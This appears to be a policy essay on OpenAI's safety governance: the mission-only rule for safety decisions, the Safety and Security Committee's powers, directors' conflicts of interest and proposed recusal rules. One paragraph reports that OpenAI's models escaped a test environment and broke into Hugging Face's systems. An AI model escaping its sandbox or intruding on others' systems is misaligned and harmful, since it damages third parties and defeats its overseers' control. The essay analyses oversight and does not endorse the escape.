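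The provision does make such arguments harder. A director who objects that shareholders would lose money must also explain how the money would serve the mission better than the delay would. Her colleagues can then ask whether the company has set any of that money aside for safety.

OpenAI Group's rule against weighing shareholders' losses in safety decisions probably does more to protect cautious directors than to restrain reckless ones. Shareholders of an ordinary public benefit corporation could complain that a director who gave up $17 billion had failed to weigh their loss, but at OpenAI Group she would breach the charter by weighing it. Reckless directors are harder to catch, because those who know the rule can avoid mentioning revenue in their emails and minutes.

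California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain has rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8, citing various safety incidents over the past year. An incident may show that people took too little care, but it is poor evidence of a breach. Paragraph 8 is about why people made a decision, so a director could follow it perfectly and still misjudge a model.

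The provision's scope is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". A decision to release a model clearly falls within the term. A military contract, a cut to the safety team's budget or a faster training schedule might not, although each could affect how safe the next model is. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to areas such as lobbying, where profit and the mission might also conflict.

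Shareholders can also put pressure on the Group's directors. Not For Private Gain's statement explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation owns 22% of the shares and votes against a removal, more than 85% of the other shares would have to support it. That much support is unlikely over one delayed model, but a director who repeatedly held up releases might worry about being removed. Shareholders cannot remove the Foundation's directors, which is one advantage of giving safety decisions to a committee of the Foundation.

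### The SSC's powers and record

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It gave the committee 90 days to make recommendations and named Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman to lead it (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to review safety practices for which he was responsible. He and Taylor left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter became its chair and it gained the authority to delay model releases.

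The California memorandum made these powers harder for OpenAI to withdraw. The committee can halt a release or require other safety measures, and it oversees model development and deployment. A contract between the Foundation and the Group must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions in this area. California's attorney general must receive a copy of that contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Kolter, the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

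The contract is not public, so outsiders don't know what happens if the committee fails to decide. If a release needs the committee's approval, a tie or a missed meeting should delay it, but if the committee has to order a halt, a tie would let the release go ahead.

The memorandum bars the SSC's chair from the company's board but says little else about who may sit on the committee. It doesn't require the members to be independent, though it does require this for the company's own committees. The memorandum itself wouldn't stop the Foundation from putting Altman back on the SSC.

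In August 2026, Inside Philanthropy listed D'Angelo and Nakasone among the committee's members. Fortune had earlier counted three members besides Kolter, so Christiano's arrival in September would have brought the total to five. If so, Kolter and Christiano can't halt a release unless at least one director who also serves the company agrees with them.

The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and in many other cases had caused a delay by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

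The chair's sworn testimony is good evidence that these delays happened and that the committee doesn't approve everything it reviews. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Two delays could be a lot or very few, depending on how many risky releases the committee reviewed. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked for little that would hurt the company much.

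In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any role in the decisions before the incident, or whether OpenAI had told it about earlier failures. The committee's authority covers development, so it could have asked about the tests, but the power to halt a release is of little use when a model causes harm before release.

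OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation. The committee knows the company and can demand information, but it may also have to judge its own oversight. That would give its members a conflict of interest even if they own no shares and run no other business. Someone outside the committee should therefore review its part in the events.

A lack of time and staff may limit the committee more than its members' conflicts of interest do. Its members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. In 2025, Not For Private Gain called for full-time staff and consulting experts so that the committee would be more than a "rubber stamp". Without that support, the committee depends on the company's employees to tell it which risks need its attention.

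Christiano's appointment added technical knowledge and open concern about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His strong opinion isn't a conflict of interest, because he gains nothing personally if his colleagues agree with him, though some investors may feel that he has prejudged the committee's work.

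### Executives decide first

The SSC usually considers a release after OpenAI's executives have reached their own view. Stokel-Walker explained that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly, so a 2% fall in its value would cost him little on paper. If he designated Greg Brockman to decide instead, the same fall would take about $600 million off Brockman's $30 billion stake. There is no public evidence that Brockman has made such a decision, but no published rule appears to prohibit it.

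The mission-only provision also may not cover this first decision. As the memorandum describes it, the provision applies to the Group's board and to members of the SSC. Altman sits on the Group's board but decides on releases as chief executive. A court might hold that he can't consider profit when he uses authority the board delegated to him, but the memorandum doesn't settle the point.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy potentially dangerous models. If they decided to deploy, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Dario Amodei was the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, became the scaling officer that month. A 2% fall in Anthropic's value would now reduce each man's $21 billion stake by about $420 million, though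 they have pledged to give away most of their shares.

Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic's 2026 prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on a dangerous model. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board. Keeping executives off the safety and risk committee, as Anthropic did in October, helps only if the committee hears about a decision in time and can stop it.

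Executives can't recuse themselves from every important product and still run the company. A developer could instead have its risk assessors report to the safety committee and the chief executive at the same time, so that the committee sees their first assessment before anyone with a large stake can soften it.

### Published proposals

Fan and Nguyen propose that American states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee. Its three members "should all be independent directors" and experts in AI safety. They would review the company's compliance framework, require regular audits and make recommendations to the full board. The two law professors modelled the committee on listed companies' audit, pay and nomination committees, and think the importance of safety justifies the cost to start-ups.

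Their proposal needs a recusal rule but doesn't include one. It would recruit committee members from universities, AI labs and elsewhere in the private sector. A researcher at a rival lab might count as independent because he has no ties to the start-up, yet his employer could gain from every delay he recommended. The antitrust ban on shared directors wouldn't keep him off the committee unless he was also a director or senior officer of the rival. The committee would only advise the board, so directors with conflicts of interest could vote against its advice.

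In an April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain asked for a majority of OpenAI's board to have "no direct or indirect personal interests" in the business. This is stricter than a ban on owning shares, because it could cover investments in suppliers or a spouse's stake. But on a board of 11, five directors could still have such interests, and they would need only one ally to win a vote. The campaign also asked for the board to have expertise, staff, a budget and prompt answers from management. In its September 2026 report, it asked OpenAI to disclose how directors handle their dual loyalties and when the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers. The campaign did not ask in either document for conflicted directors to stay out of safety votes.

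Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider a wider range of designs in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*. They set out options for the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, resources and decision-making, including whether its decisions should bind the company. They leave the choice to the company, which could use their approach to design a strict board or a purely advisory one.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires directors with a conflict of interest to withdraw from a safety decision. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. The EU code, published in 2025, asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, for example to a board committee.

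| Text | What it asks for | Recusal rule for safety votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 rule | Only a minority of directors may hold stakes | Yes, for directors with stakes, if investors' interests may conflict with the mission |
| California memorandum | An independent majority on the company's board, and an SSC chair from outside it | No, but only the mission may count |
| Fan and Nguyen | A committee of three independent experts | No |
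| Not For Private Gain | A majority without personal interests, and more disclosure | No |
| Schuett, Reuel and Carlier | A choice of designs | Left to the company |
| SB 53 and the EU code | Published procedures and assigned responsibilities | No |

SB 53 doesn't require a recusal rule, but it could make one enforceable. A developer that wrote the rule into its safety framework would risk a fine for ignoring it. But Not For Private Gain reported that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code leaves out the responsibilities that the company's older, voluntary framework gives the Safety Advisory Group. As of September, the voluntary framework also didn't reflect the SSC's power under the memorandum to stop a release.

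The best arrangement for OpenAI would probably combine all three standards. The SSC would make the final decision on risky releases, and only directors who do not run a competitor, customer or supplier could sit on it. D'Angelo would have to leave the committee, and Kolter would have to give up his interest in the testing firm or hand over any decision that could affect it. Most members would come from outside the company's board, so the Foundation would need to recruit at least one more director who is not on that board. The committee would record its reasons before each release, and any model above an agreed level of risk would need a majority's approval before release.

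This would sometimes delay a safe and useful model because a part-time director was ill or two members disagreed. The Foundation could reduce these delays by appointing substitutes in advance and giving the committee its own staff. It could also let executives release low-risk models without a vote, as long as someone other than those executives decided which models were low-risk.
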